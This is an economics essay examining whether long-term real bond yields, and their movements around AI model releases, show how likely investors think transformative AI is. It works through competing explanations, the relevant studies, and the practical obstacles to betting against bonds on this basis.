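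Investors could come to believe in a 10% or 20% chance of transformative AI within 30 years, and nobody would be able to distinguish the effect on yields from ordinary movements. If the two-percentage-point rise in yields in 2022 had been due entirely to transformative AI, the chance that investors gave it would have gone from zero to 45% in a single year. Chow and colleagues thought inflation, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were much more plausible causes. On the same assumption, the smaller rise between the end of 2022 and March 2026 would correspond to a move from zero to 29%.

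To use the level of yields as evidence, rather than changes in them, we need to know what the yield would be if investors thought transformative AI was impossible. The next table assumes a value for this baseline yield and attributes any difference between it and the actual yield of 2.75% in March 2026 entirely to AI.

| Assumed 30-year real yield without transformative AI | Implied chance of arrival within 30 years |
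|---|---|
| 2.75% | 0% |
| 1.6% (end of 2022) | 29% |
| 0.7% (average for 2022) | 46% |
| −0.4% (start of 2022) | 61% |

These figures show how much the answer depends on a number that nobody can observe, and they aren't estimates of what investors believe. The model in the post doesn't reliably supply that number, because it gives a real rate of 2.8% with no chance of transformative AI, which was 1.2 points above the actual rate at the time. Chow and colleagues say that this kind of error is well known and that their model is more useful for changes in rates than for their levels. But the error is larger than the whole effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI.

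Real yields can differ greatly from what the Ramsey rule predicts. In autumn 2021, the UK government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4%, so its buyers accepted getting back about 30 pence of purchasing power for every pound. Under the rule, with ρ at 1% and σ at 1, they would have to have expected consumption to shrink by 3.4% a year for half a century, so they must have had other reasons to buy the bond.

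If investors expected transformative AI very soon, the effect on yields would be large enough to detect despite these complications. Suppose they thought it had a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, with the same annual risk continuing after that. This would add 6.9 percentage points to the 30-year yield. To fit a yield of 2.75%, the yield without AI would have to be about −4.2%, far lower than anything in 2022. We can therefore be fairly confident that bond investors as a group don't hold this view.

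A 20% chance of transformative AI within ten years is much harder to rule out. If the same annual risk continued, it would add 2.2 percentage points to the yield, leaving a yield without AI of about 0.5%, close to the average for 2022. So the post's "decisive" rejection applies to a chance of about 50% within ten years, but not clearly to a 20% chance.

A belief may be correct even if yields are inconsistent with it, because investors can be wrong and may have little reason to bet on a future in which money loses its value.

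### Growth through new goods

The link between growth and interest rates depends on an extra dollar becoming less valuable as people get richer. This is plausible if growth means more of the same things, since a tenth pair of shoes is worth less to most people than the first. But growth also brings things nobody could buy before, and Decker (2025) argues in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* that this could make interest rates fall as AGI approaches. If goods cost the same but become much better, a dollar will bring more benefit in the future than it does today, so people will want to save more, which would push rates down.

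Suppose AI makes someone ten times richer, but also leads to a medical treatment that would give her ten more healthy years and cost most of her new income. She would still have plenty of uses for an extra dollar. If she expected the treatment to exist in 2045, she might start saving for it now.

Chow and colleagues largely accept this. They cite work by the economist Philip Trammell showing that new goods can keep an extra dollar valuable forever, even as consumption grows without limit. In that case, they say, the prospect of AI that goes well would not affect real rates. They make a similar concession for a world in which people care only about how much they consume relative to others, because growth that raised everyone's consumption equally would leave an extra dollar just as valuable to each person. But they reply that real rates would still rise in both cases if investors expected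 extinction, since no one would be alive to use the new goods.

Decker's objection to the original argument uses the example of a television that has become both cheaper and better, but inflation-linked bonds adjust for at least part of that change. When a television improves and its price stays the same, the agencies that measure inflation try to count this as a price cut. If they succeed, the bond pays fewer dollars, so its holder doesn't get the whole benefit of each dollar buying more. The agencies can't do this for something entirely new, because it has no earlier price, so the objection is stronger for a cure for ageing than for better televisions.

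Past growth also came partly from new goods. The paper's data covers the decades in which people first bought mobile phones and internet connections, and real rates still tended to be higher when forecasters expected faster growth. For the objection to remove the effect completely, new goods would have to make up a much larger share of growth from AI than of growth since the 1980s. That is possible, since a technology that could do the work of scientists might produce inventions faster than it increased the output of existing goods. But at 30% annual growth, people would be about 14 times richer after ten years and 190 times richer after 20, and new goods would have to keep being good enough, and expensive enough, to make an extra dollar nearly as valuable as it is now.

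If they were, yields would respond only to the risk of extinction, and the response would be small unless that risk were very high. A 10% chance of extinction within 30 years would add about a third of a percentage point to the 30-year yield, a sixth of its rise in 2022.

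## Why do bond yields fall when AI models are released?

If investors think transformative AI would bring either very fast growth or extinction, news that it is getting closer should raise long-term interest rates. We can test this by comparing yields shortly before and after such news, which doesn't require knowing what yields would be without AI. Andrews and Farboodi did this for the releases of major AI models and found that yields fell.

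### Thirty release dates

The July 2026 version of their paper covers flagship models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. These four companies' models most often ranked near the top of Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote between two models' answers. From the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to December 2025, the companies released flagship models on 30 dates, 16 of them in 2025. On average, yields on US government bonds fell between 30 trading days (about six weeks) before a release and 30 trading days after it, by more than 10 basis points at some maturities.

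Sixteen such periods can't fit into one year without overlapping, so a simple average counts some days several times. The main estimates therefore come from a regression that divides each day's change in yields among all the releases near that day. This works if the effects of nearby releases add up and yields respond to every release roughly the same way.

Inflation reports, bank failures and the Federal Reserve also moved yields in these years, so Andrews and Farboodi had to check whether the falls could be coincidence. In their permutation test, they drew 5,000 sets of random dates, matching the number of real releases in each year, and counted how often these produced an equally extreme change. This test assumes that release dates are independent, which is doubtful if companies rush out models in response to rivals' releases. Their time-shift test instead keeps the real dates and shifts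 the yield data backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. Because this requires so much data after the last release, the test leaves out everything after 7 July 2025.

They also divided the releases by how Metaculus's median forecast date for the first general AI system moved. The date moved earlier around 17 releases, suggesting faster progress than forecasters had expected, and later around the other 13. The next table gives p-values, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if releases had nothing to do with yields. The p-values are corrected for testing bonds of many maturities, which makes a striking result more likely to occur by chance.

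| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Time shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with an earlier AGI date | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 with an earlier AGI date | Time shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with a later AGI date | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 with a later AGI date | Time shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |

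The evidence from all 30 releases is modest. Only one of the four p-values is below the usual 0.05 threshold, and both 30-day results could easily be due to chance. The correction also doesn't account for having tried two windows. Doubling the smaller p-value to account for this raises the permutation result for all releases to 0.078. For the 17 releases with good news about progress, the doubled p-values are 0.014 for the permutation test and 0.06 for the time-shift test.

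A large fall in one group and a small one in the other don't by themselves prove that the groups differ. A more direct test is whether yields fell most around the releases that brought the AGI date forward most. They did in the 15-day window, where the rank correlation for ten-year TIPS was 0.61 (1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly) and the corrected p-value across all bonds was 0.003. In the 30-day window, the correlation was only 0.22 and the corrected p-value was 0.441. Other news may have obscured the relationship over the longer period, or the relationship may not have lasted.

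### Could something else explain the timing?

Leaving out any one of the 17 release dates makes little difference to Andrews and Farboodi's results. That includes the release of GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, when investors had another obvious reason to buy government bonds and so lower yields. When any two or three dates are left out, yields still fall around the remaining releases, though for some combinations the fall is no longer statistically significant. Yields on longer-term bonds, at least, also still fall after controlling for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of economic news.

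I find the timing harder to explain.

Yields started to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the average release, when the public could not yet use the model. Andrews and Farboodi point out that some outsiders get early access. The evaluation group METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before release. But that is too late to explain a fall that begins two or three weeks before. A few testers also seem unlikely to move one of the most liquid markets in the world, though rumours may have reached more investors.

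An earlier version of *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (Lustig, Kung and Paron, 2026) gives a more reassuring picture. It reports that, across 17 releases, the ten-year yield fell by 6.6 basis points in a three-day window and 9.0 over fifteen days, so most of the fall came close to the release.

Andrews and Farboodi published that earlier version in September 2025. It covered only releases in 2023 and 2024, and they interpreted the falls as a sign that investors expected slower consumption growth, saw less chance of extreme outcomes, or both. The 2026 version adds the launch of ChatGPT and the 2025 releases, uses the regression to deal with overlapping windows, and moves the Chinese developer DeepSeek to a secondary sample. It gives much more weight to economic models in which yields fall even though investors expect faster growth. They were already using the 15-day window in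 2025, so they did not choose it to suit the newer releases.

### Slower growth or fewer extremes

Under the Ramsey rule, a fall in real interest rates means investors expect slower growth or see less chance of a future in which money is worthless. To estimate how much these beliefs changed, Andrews and Farboodi looked at the real rates that TIPS prices imply for years beyond the next ten. For instance, if a 10-year bond yields 2% and a 20-year bond yields 2.5%, the implied rate for the second decade is about 3%.

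Around the average release, these distant rates fell by 0.098 percentage points compared with other dates. If σ is 2, each point of expected growth adds two points to the real rate, so expected annual consumption growth would have fallen by 0.049 points. If expected growth didn't change, the annual chance of extinction or unlimited abundance would have fallen by 0.098 points.

Greater uncertainty about growth seems to have played little part in the fall. It could lower yields by giving people a reason to save, but uncertainty about a permanent growth rate compounds, so it should lower rates more at longer horizons. The fall was about the same size throughout the second decade.

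A smaller chance of extreme outcomes can't be the whole explanation either. An ordinary bond and a TIPS that pay out on the same date would both be worthless after extinction, so a change in that risk should move their prices by the same percentage. But long-term ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to TIPS around releases, probably because investors expected less inflation.

### Do the falls add up?

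Over 30 releases, the estimates add up to a fall of 1.47 percentage points in expected annual growth or 2.93 points in the annual chance of an extreme outcome. Both are hard to believe. If investors started from the 1.8% growth that Chow and colleagues assumed for an economy without transformative AI, they would now expect about 0.3%. The annual chance of an extreme outcome could have fallen by 2.93 points only if it was at least that high when ChatGPT came out, and a constant annual chance that high would mean at least a 59% chance over 30 years.

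The 30-year real yield instead rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.75% in March 2026. If AI releases had lowered long-term real rates by 2.93 percentage points, there would have to have been a large offsetting rise, of about four percentage points, from inflation, central banks and government borrowing.

Part of the problem is that multiplying the 0.098 figure by thirty counts the average day more than twice. The figure is a simple average over windows of 60 trading days, without the regression's correction for overlap. Thirty such windows contain 1,800 daily changes, but the whole period has only about 820 trading days. If this inflates the total in proportion, the corrected total is about 1.3 points, and other forces would have had to raise real rates by about 2.5 points, which is still large but less implausible.

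Yields may also have recovered after the windows ended, or risen when no model came out. Investors who expect a steady flow of good models should treat a month without a release as slightly bad news, so the effect of a release could partly reverse. The falls accumulate only if releases keep surprising investors in the same direction.

### Open-weight models

In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) offers another reason why the total may be small. Nearly all the models in the 2025 version of Andrews and Farboodi's study were closed, meaning that their developers keep the weights, or internal parameters, private. Björkegren added open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run, from companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral. The resulting sample ran to August 2025 and had 24 closed models and 23 open ones.

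Over a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, 30-year government bond yields fell by 13 to 18 basis points for closed models and rose by 11 to 15 for open ones. When Björkegren combined the two groups, the average effect was close to zero. TIPS yields showed a similar but weaker pattern, falling by 7 to 10 basis points for closed models and rising by 7 to 9 for open ones.

The falls around closed releases are better established than the rises around open ones, which are indistinguishable from the general trend in some of the checks. Björkegren also tried dividing the models by performance, distance from the best existing model, the direction of the Metaculus forecast and, for open models, whether the developer was Chinese. None of these produced a clear difference. Trying five divisions, including open versus closed, makes it more likely that one will look important by luck.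 But the p-value for the difference between open and closed releases was below 0.01, so multiplying it by five to correct for this would still leave it below 0.05.

The two kinds of release are hard to separate because they often come close together. DeepSeek released its open model R1 on 20 January 2025, and Google and OpenAI released closed models on 30 and 31 January. Many trading days therefore fall in all three windows, and the regression has to divide each day's change among the three releases.

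Björkegren found no clear difference in how yields responded to releases that moved Metaculus's forecast AGI date earlier and those that moved it later. This seems to conflict with Andrews and Farboodi, whose most significant results depend on that difference. If news of faster progress lowers yields when the model is closed and raises them when it is open, mixing the two kinds of release would hide the effect. Björkegren's estimates show a slight pattern of this kind but are extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their own sample, yields still fell around releases that brought the AGI date forward, but the result was less statistically significant.

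The difference between closed and open models makes more sense if bond prices depend on who benefits from AI. A change in expected growth is a less plausible explanation, because closed models would have to make investors expect slower growth and open models faster growth, even though the technology is much the same.

### When bondholders don't own the AI

Suppose shareholders consume $40 of every $100 in an economy and workers consume $60. AI then raises total consumption to $150 over ten years, with shareholders consuming $105 and workers $45. If σ is 1, an extra dollar in ten years is worth 60/45, or 1.33, times as much to a worker as it would be if workers still consumed $60. If workers set the price of safe bonds, they will pay a third more for a ten-year bond, which lowers its yield by about 2.9 percentage points. If everyone's consumption had grown by 50% instead, the yield would have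 risen by about 4 points.

Maresca's 2026 model depends on this kind of inequality. In it, interest rates fall while growth rises from 2% to 11%. According to the abstract reproduced on Marginal Revolution, the safe rate falls to near zero and the equity premium, the extra return investors get for holding shares instead of safe assets, grows from 6% to over 20%.

Shareholders in the example above would want to borrow from workers, because a future dollar is worth much less to them. If they could borrow freely, they would push the interest rate back up. The explanation works only if something limits this borrowing, such as lenders' rules or shareholders' fear of taking on debt when their AI gains are uncertain. It also requires that workers keep buying bonds instead of the shares that would protect them against losing their jobs to AI.

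This account fits Björkegren's results fairly well. A closed model's profits go mainly to its developer and the developer's investors, while an open model lets many businesses use AI cheaply, so investors may expect its benefits to spread more widely. The size of the effect fits less well. Maresca's abstract describes the effect on bond yields as negative but "muted" at all maturities, even when AI spreads quickly. A single fall of 10 basis points is muted, but repeated falls of that size around successive releases are not.

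### A glut of savings

Rich people save a larger share of their income than others do. If AI moves income from workers to the owners of capital, total saving could therefore rise, and the larger supply of savings would lower interest rates. Unlike the previous explanation, this one doesn't require bondholders to become poorer.

Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, models this with capital owners who value wealth for its own sake as well as for what it buys. Once the economy has settled down, the interest rate is

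R = ρ / (1 + θW)

where ρ is impatience, W is the owners' wealth and θ is the strength of their desire for wealth. If ρ is 4% and θW is one third, the rate is 3%. Doubling the owners' wealth lowers it to 2.4%.

In the January version of the paper, Caballero emphasised a feedback loop in which growing wealth lowers the return that investors require, which supports high share prices and further investment. In the July revision, the interest rate rises during the boom because optimistic investors want to build so much. It falls only later, if the economy has installed enough AI capital before the optimism fades. Otherwise, the economy goes back to where it started.

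The revised model poorly fits what happened around releases. An AI release that brings AGI closer should raise short-term real rates, because it encourages the boom, and lower rates only for the distant years after the boom. But Andrews and Farboodi found that TIPS yields fell most at the shortest maturities around the 17 releases with good news about progress. The explanation also requires capital owners to feel richer, but the S&P 500 and Nvidia's share price moved little over the whole window. However, the model describes a boom lasting years, so a few weeks around each release may be too short to test it.

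### Safer public finances

Both of those explanations treat US government bonds as safe. Lustig and colleagues argue instead that good news about AI makes them safer, because faster growth helps the government repay its debt.

The Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year lower for a decade, the US government would lose $572 billion in revenue but save only $43 billion on programmes such as Social Security and Medicare. Medicare's costs depend mainly on how many people turn 65, which has little to do with productivity. Faster growth would raise revenue by much more than spending, leaving more money to pay bondholders.

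They calculate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt, about 4% of its market value. It would also lower yields on ordinary government bonds by about 70 basis points, though a breakdown later in the same post uses 101 basis points. The calculation accounts for growth also raising real interest rates. Without that effect, the debt would gain $2.5 trillion in value.

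If this is right, tiny changes in expected growth can explain the falls in yields around releases. A fall of 9 basis points would need expected growth to rise by only about 0.013 percentage points. A rise this small would be consistent with a modestly useful technology, although Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take seriously the possibility of a transformative impact from AI. Even 30 falls of 9 basis points would need a total rise of only about 0.4 points in expected growth.

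The calculation depends heavily on the distant future. Under the CBO's projections, the government's taxes minus its non-interest spending over the next 30 years have a present value of −$12.5 trillion. Lustig and colleagues therefore assume surpluses after 2055 large enough to justify what investors pay for the debt today. Investors who doubt those surpluses will appear have less reason to value bonds this way.

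The government may also fail to keep the gains. Lustig and colleagues note that Congress cut taxes in 2001 and 2003, after the surpluses of the late 1990s. Economists at Brookings and the Federal Reserve estimate in a working paper that AI could cut the US deficit by $2.2 trillion by 2036, but that disruption from AI could cancel more than half of this (reported in Bove 2026). The United States also taxes capital more lightly than labour (Yale Budget Lab, reported in Fortune 2026), so tax revenue may grow more slowly than the economy if AI replaces workers. The fiscal argument is therefore more convincing for AI that makes workers more productive than for AI that does most of their jobs.

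The market evidence that yields fall because government debt looks safer is mixed. Long-term ordinary government bonds gained value relative to TIPS, which fits the idea that investors became less worried about the government inflating away its debt. But the price of insurance against a US government default within five years mostly didn't move around releases, according to Andrews and Farboodi. Yields on corporate bonds also fell around the releases with good news. If only the government had become safer, the gap between corporate and government yields should have widened around those releases, but it widened around the disappointing ones. AI news may also change how risky companies look, though, which would affect the gap too.

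PIMCO, a large asset manager that specialises in bonds, finds the argument plausible. It suggests that AI could lower real interest rates over the medium term through cautious saving and better expectations for public finances. PIMCO cites Andrews and Farboodi as well as Lustig and colleagues, so its view isn't independent evidence about why earlier investors bought bonds.

### A race to own AI

A year before his paper on falling rates, Maresca reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025). In that paper's model, AI takes over all human work when it arrives, and households receive the income from that work in proportion to the capital they own at the time. A household with 10% more capital than another gets 10% more of the income.

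Everyone therefore wants to own as much capital as possible before AI arrives. Bonds give no claim on AI labour, so they have to pay a much higher interest rate to attract buyers. But all households begin with the same wealth and save at the same rate, so they give up consumption without getting ahead of each other.

| Source of the AI timeline | One-year rate, no race | One-year rate, race | 30-year rate, no race | 30-year rate, race |
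|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 3.05% | 9.85% | 7.21% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus | 3.07% | 16.34% | 5.66% | 12.47% |

These numbers shouldn't be taken literally, since households in the model begin by saving around 80% of the economy's output, which Maresca admits is extreme. But the direction of the effect matters, because if investors were in such a race, good news about AI should make them sell bonds and buy shares, and yields should rise.

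The two models differ mainly in how far bond buyers can share in AI's profits. In the 2025 model, bond buyers also compete to own AI, so they will hold bonds only if the return makes up for falling behind in that competition. In the 2026 model, the people who set the price of bonds have little share in AI's profits and want protection in case their wages fall. Real investors include both kinds, and their relative importance could change as more people buy AI shares.

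### How to tell the explanations apart

The most useful evidence would be frequent surveys of bond investors' long-term growth forecasts. If those forecasts rose around model releases while yields fell, the simplest explanation, that yields fell because investors expected less growth, would be wrong. The professional surveys that economists usually rely on are too infrequent to show changes within a few weeks.

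Comparing government bond yields with interest-rate swap rates would help to test the fiscal explanation. In an interest-rate swap, two parties exchange fixed payments for ones that follow short-term rates, so the payments don't depend on whether the US government repays its bonds. If AI news makes government debt safer, government yields should fall relative to swap rates, whereas if it changes how much people want to save, the two should fall together.

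| Explanation | Growth forecasts after good AI news | Government yields relative to swap rates | Yields after an open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower growth | Fall | Little change | Fall, if investors see it as similar news |
| Bondholders don't own the AI | Rise | Little change | Fall less, or rise |
| Savings glut | Rise | Little change | Fall less, or rise |
| Safer public finances | Rise | Fall | Fall |

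Björkegren's results on open-weight models favour the two explanations that depend on who owns AI, which are a savings glut and fear of losing wages. An open model that helps businesses across the economy should raise tax revenue at least as much as a closed one, so the fiscal explanation gives no obvious reason for yields to rise. To distinguish between the other two, economists would need to know who buys bonds around releases. Buying by wealthy households with large gains on shares would suggest a savings glut, while buying by households with few shares would suggest fear of losing wages.

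None of the explanations easily accounts for why yields did not rise around disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those releases may not have been bad news overall. The forecast on another Metaculus question, whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, rose by an average of 0.5 points around the 13 "disappointing" releases and 1.3 points around the other 17. But that forecast was already above 95% by late 2023, so nearly all of the change comes from the few releases before then.

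### What this means for low interest rates

If expecting transformative AI can also lower interest rates, low rates are weaker evidence that investors don't expect it. The forecaster in the earlier example went from 25% to 10% because she thought rates this low had a 60% chance of occurring if transformative AI weren't coming and a 20% chance if it were. Suppose she thinks there is a 40% chance that one of the rival explanations is right, in which case the chance of low rates would be 60% whether or not transformative AI were coming. The chance of low rates if it is coming then rises to 36% (0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 60%), and her forecast falls only to 17%.

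Someone who finds the race to own AI more convincing should lower their forecast instead. If rates this low would occur only 5% of the time with transformative AI on the way, the forecast falls from 25% to less than 3%. So two people who agree about how well investors use information can still draw very different conclusions from the same 30-year real yield of 2.75%.

The rise in yields since 2022 is just as ambiguous. Investors expecting AI to bring growth may have contributed to it, or AI may have held yields down while inflation and government borrowing pushed them up by more. The falls in yields around model releases don't show which happened, because they cover only short periods and may reverse.

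Low rates are still stronger evidence against investors expecting extinction soon than against their expecting rapid growth. The rival explanations for low yields are a share in AI's profits, a large stock of savings and sound public finances. None of these would give bond buyers who expected everyone to die soon a reason to accept low yields, because they would not live to benefit.

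## Could an investor profit from foreseeing transformative AI?

Prices reflect a fact because someone who knows it can make money by trading on it. Suppose a bond trader learned for certain that AI would either kill everyone in 2040 or make everyone very rich. Low yields are evidence against such an event only if she would gain by pushing them up, and it isn't obvious that she would.

### Payouts that come too late

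Someone who wins a bet on an election can spend the money within days of the result, but winning a bet on transformative AI may bring little benefit. If AI causes human extinction, the winner will be dead when the bet pays, and if it creates universal abundance, she will no longer need the money. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* (Jakob, 2023) uses this problem to argue against Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's reading of low interest rates.

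Jakob imagines a machine that pays out $100 one day after transformative AI arrives. An investor on the last day before then would pay nothing for it, because she would have no use for the $100. A buyer the day before that could not resell it, so he would pay nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to today. If the machine paid out in an ordinary world, with interest for the delay, patient investors would pay almost $100 for it now, even without knowing the date.

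An investor who expects transformative AI can still spend more while money is useful. Suppose someone has $5 million and plans to spend $100,000 a year for 50 years. She then learns that there is a 50% chance of the world ending in five years. If her savings earn no interest and each doubling of her spending is worth the same to her, her best plan is to spend $182,000 a year for five years and $91,000 a year after that. This benefits her about as much as spending 3% more every year under the old plan, so she might not bother to switch.

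She spends an extra $409,000 over the five years. More than 400,000 people like her, with a combined wealth of about $2 trillion, would have to do the same to withdraw 1% of the $17 trillion that private investors held in US government bonds in early 2023. Jakob thinks that interest rates would not respond until something like tens of millions of people changed how much they save. If so, rates reflect the views of upper-middle-class savers more than those of the best-informed investors.

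The argument uses Chow and colleagues' assumption that a dollar will be nearly worthless after transformative AI arrives. Jakob finds this unrealistic, as do many investors, some of whom have bet on AI through shares because they expect wealth to matter afterwards. But dropping the assumption also weakens the case that interest rates would rise, because people who expect to need their savings have less reason to stop saving.

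### Selling before the event

Chow and colleagues argue that a trader can profit before transformative AI arrives, once other investors see it coming. She can short a long-term bond, which means borrowing it, selling it, and buying it back at a lower price after yields have risen.

The possible profit is large. A 30-year zero-coupon bond makes a single payment at the end, and when its yield rises by two percentage points, its price is multiplied by

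e^(−30 × 0.02) = 0.55.

A trader who sold $100 worth of these bonds could buy them back for $55 and keep $45. The next table shows the result for other changes in the yield soon after the sale.

| Change in yield | Cost of buying back the bonds | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| −2 points | $182 | −$82 |
| −1 point | $135 | −$35 |
| +1 point | $74 | +$26 |
| +2 points | $55 | +$45 |
| +3 points | $41 | +$59 |

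To make $45, she needs other investors to change their minds a lot. If a dollar would be worthless after transformative AI, a bond loses 45% of its value when investors go from ignoring transformative AI to giving it a 45% chance of arriving within 30 years. If they moved only to 10%, she would make $10.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, thinks other investors won't accept this early enough for someone who foresees it to profit. In his comments on Chow and colleagues' post, he describes a prediction market as a way of carrying future observations back to the present. Everyone will eventually know who won an election, so a trader who works it out early can count on the price moving towards her forecast. If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to agree that she was right. Yudkowsky also thinks it very unlikely that everyone will agree two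 years beforehand, as they could if an asteroid were on its way.

He concludes that bond prices show only that investors don't expect everyone to become convinced in the next few years that doom is imminent. He imagines the best-informed bond traders taking time off a week before the end to be with their families, but still not trading on what they know.

Chow and colleagues replied that this objection would rule out any bet against a wrong price, since every such bet relies on the market correcting itself later. In their original post, they had argued that a trader could refuse the bet on these grounds only if she expected AI both to be hostile to human interests and to take over practically overnight.

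The first reply is weaker for this bet than for most others. A trader who shorts overpriced shares can wait for the company's profits to disappoint, even if nobody agrees with her in the meantime. Someone who shorts bonds because she expects extinction needs yields to rise beforehand, while she can still use the money. The point about speed is stronger, because yields could rise in time if AI made economies grow much faster for several years before it became dangerous. AI companies could also push yields up by borrowing to build data centres, even if no saver changed their mind about the future.

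Whether the trade is worthwhile therefore depends on how likely investors are to come round before transformative AI arrives. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that investors come round and yields rise by two points, and a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives first. The trader has an even chance of collecting her $45, which is worth $22.50 on average, and she waits an average of five years. If the position costs her $3 a year and she keeps replacing her bonds with new 30-year ones, her expected profit is $7.50. Now suppose the chance that investors come round is only 2% a year. Her chance of collecting falls to one in six, the average wait rises to more than eight years, and her expected loss is $17.50.

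### The cost of waiting

The $3 a year is invented, but short positions do cost money to hold. The trader pays a fee to whoever lends her the bonds. The bonds also gain value as their payment date approaches, and the interest she earns on the cash from the sale may not cover that increase.

Chow and colleagues suggested shorting LTPZ, a fund that holds long-term TIPS. Soon after their post came out, an investor found that borrowing shares in the fund cost between 4% and 6.4% a year. They also mentioned TTT, a fund that bets against ordinary long-term government bonds with triple leverage, and calculated that it would return 162% if yields rose by three percentage points. If that rise took ten years, the return would be about 10% a year, roughly what shares have returned over long periods. TTT had also lost about 85% of its value over the previous decade. An investor who thought a 162% gain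 and an 80% loss were equally likely would expect to make 41% over ten years, or 3.5% a year, from a very risky investment.

A trader who shorted a 30-year zero-coupon TIPS at the end of 2022, when the yield was 1.6%, would have made roughly 22% by March 2026, when it had risen to 2.75%, provided the cash from her sale kept up with inflation. A borrowing fee of 4% a year would have taken about half of that profit. But the rise in yields probably had more to do with monetary policy than with AI. Traders can lose money in a recession despite being right about AI, or make money from inflation despite being wrong, so it could take decades to tell from their profits which of them understood AI best.

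She also has to be able to cover any losses before yields rise. Suppose she has $100 of her own and shorts $200 worth of bonds. If yields fall by one point, she loses $70 and has $30 left as security for bonds that would cost $270 to buy back. Her broker will demand more money (a margin call) and close the position if she can't pay. If yields rise by three points after that, she makes nothing from having been right. A one-point fall wouldn't be extraordinary, since the 30-year real yield moved by two points in 2022 alone. She can reduce the risk by shorting less, but then she also moves the price less.

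Professional investors have a further problem, because they mostly trade with other people's money. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models fund managers whose clients judge them by recent returns. When a wrong price gets worse, a manager who has bet against it loses money and clients withdraw their funds, just when the trade has become most attractive. The manager may then have to close the position, which pushes the price further from its correct value.

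Suppose a fund with $100 million shorts $100 million worth of the bonds. Yields first fall by one point, and the fund loses $35 million. Its clients can't tell whether the manager is wrong or just early, so they withdraw half of the remaining $65 million, and she halves the position. Yields then rise by three points, to two points above where they began. If the clients had stayed, they would have $145 million, a gain of 45%. Counting what they withdrew, they have $105 million, a gain of only 5%, even though the manager's forecast was correct.

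Fund managers have even weaker personal incentives to bet on transformative AI. Yudkowsky points out that a trader who bets on doom will be dead if they are right, and will be embarrassed and lose their job if they are wrong. Pension funds own many of the longest bonds, but would struggle to justify selling them on the grounds that their members won't live to retire. Many employees of trading firms that specialise in short-term price differences know the arguments about AI, but these firms don't usually make bets that take years to pay off.

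Chow and colleagues estimated that if markets were wrong about transformative AI, there was easily $1 trillion to be made in US government bonds alone. That is a good reason for investors to look into the question, but the $1 trillion is what they would gain together if the price were corrected. Each investor still has to decide whether to hold a costly position until the others join in.

### Do traders think about transformative AI at all?

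Another critic of the post argued that traders have no probability of transformative AI in mind, so the price can't reflect one. This critic thinks that hardly any traders had considered the danger, whereas Yudkowsky thinks that even traders who understood it would have no incentive to act on it.

A commenter who traded interest rates for a large hedge fund gave some support for this at the time. He said that nobody in that market talked about AI causing a massive increase in growth, and that interest-rate traders ignore events more than a year or two away, even when they know the date.

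Chow and colleagues answered that many people in finance were thinking about these issues. One of them also argued that the best-informed traders can set a price even if most people have never thought about the question, because those traders have the most to gain from trading. Another defender of the post added that if transformative AI is coming, traders are missing a chance to profit whether they have dismissed it or never considered it.

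That last point matters to someone deciding whether to trade, but a reader who wants to use the price as evidence needs to know why yields are low. Low yields are a reason to doubt that transformative AI is near only if traders have considered the possibility and think it unlikely.

The claim that traders don't think about AI was much more plausible in January 2023 than it is now. By 2026, bond investors such as PIMCO were publishing their views on AI and real interest rates, though this doesn't show that they had estimated the probability of 30% growth or extinction. And since PIMCO thinks AI could lower real rates, investors who think carefully about AI may buy the bonds that they should sell according to Chow and colleagues' argument.

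### How far can a small group move a price?

Suppose that the owners of 1% of investors' wealth put the chance of transformative AI within 30 years at 80%, and everyone else puts it at 2%. In the model by Wolfers and Zitzewitz, the price of an event contract is the average belief weighted by wealth:

0.01 × 80% + 0.99 × 2% = 2.8%.

The believers have raised the price by less than one cent. If bond prices reflected the same average, and a dollar were worthless after transformative AI, the believers would add less than three basis points to the 30-year yield. Nobody could detect that, because yields often move more in a day. The believers would need 23% of the wealth to raise the average to 20%.

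Believers could borrow to make larger trades. If they traded as if they had five times their wealth, the average would be about 6%. But borrowing makes margin calls more likely, and other investors would trade against them. When believers sell bonds and yields rise, a pension fund that has never considered transformative AI buys the bonds because a safe asset now offers a better return.

In their post, Chow and colleagues describe asset prices as, crudely, a wealth-weighted average of investors' beliefs. This is hard to reconcile with the reply that the best-informed traders set the price, unless those traders control a lot of money or can persuade others. One co-author pointed out that prices can change without much trading. When a company announces a takeover, for example, its share price jumps at once because everyone draws the same conclusion. But this requires investors to agree, and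 they don't agree about transformative AI.

In most markets, well-informed investors become more influential over time because they win repeatedly, have more to invest, and attract imitators. But transformative AI happens only once, and by then it is too late for the winners to reinvest. People who expect it can grow richer beforehand from smaller forecasts, such as which companies will sell more chips, but those profits also go to many people who are right about chips and don't expect transformative AI. A group can also get rich without moving the wider market. Yudkowsky gives the example of the traders who foresaw the 2008 financial crisis and made huge profits, but never had enough money to change prices across the economy in advance.

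### The Caplan and Yudkowsky bet

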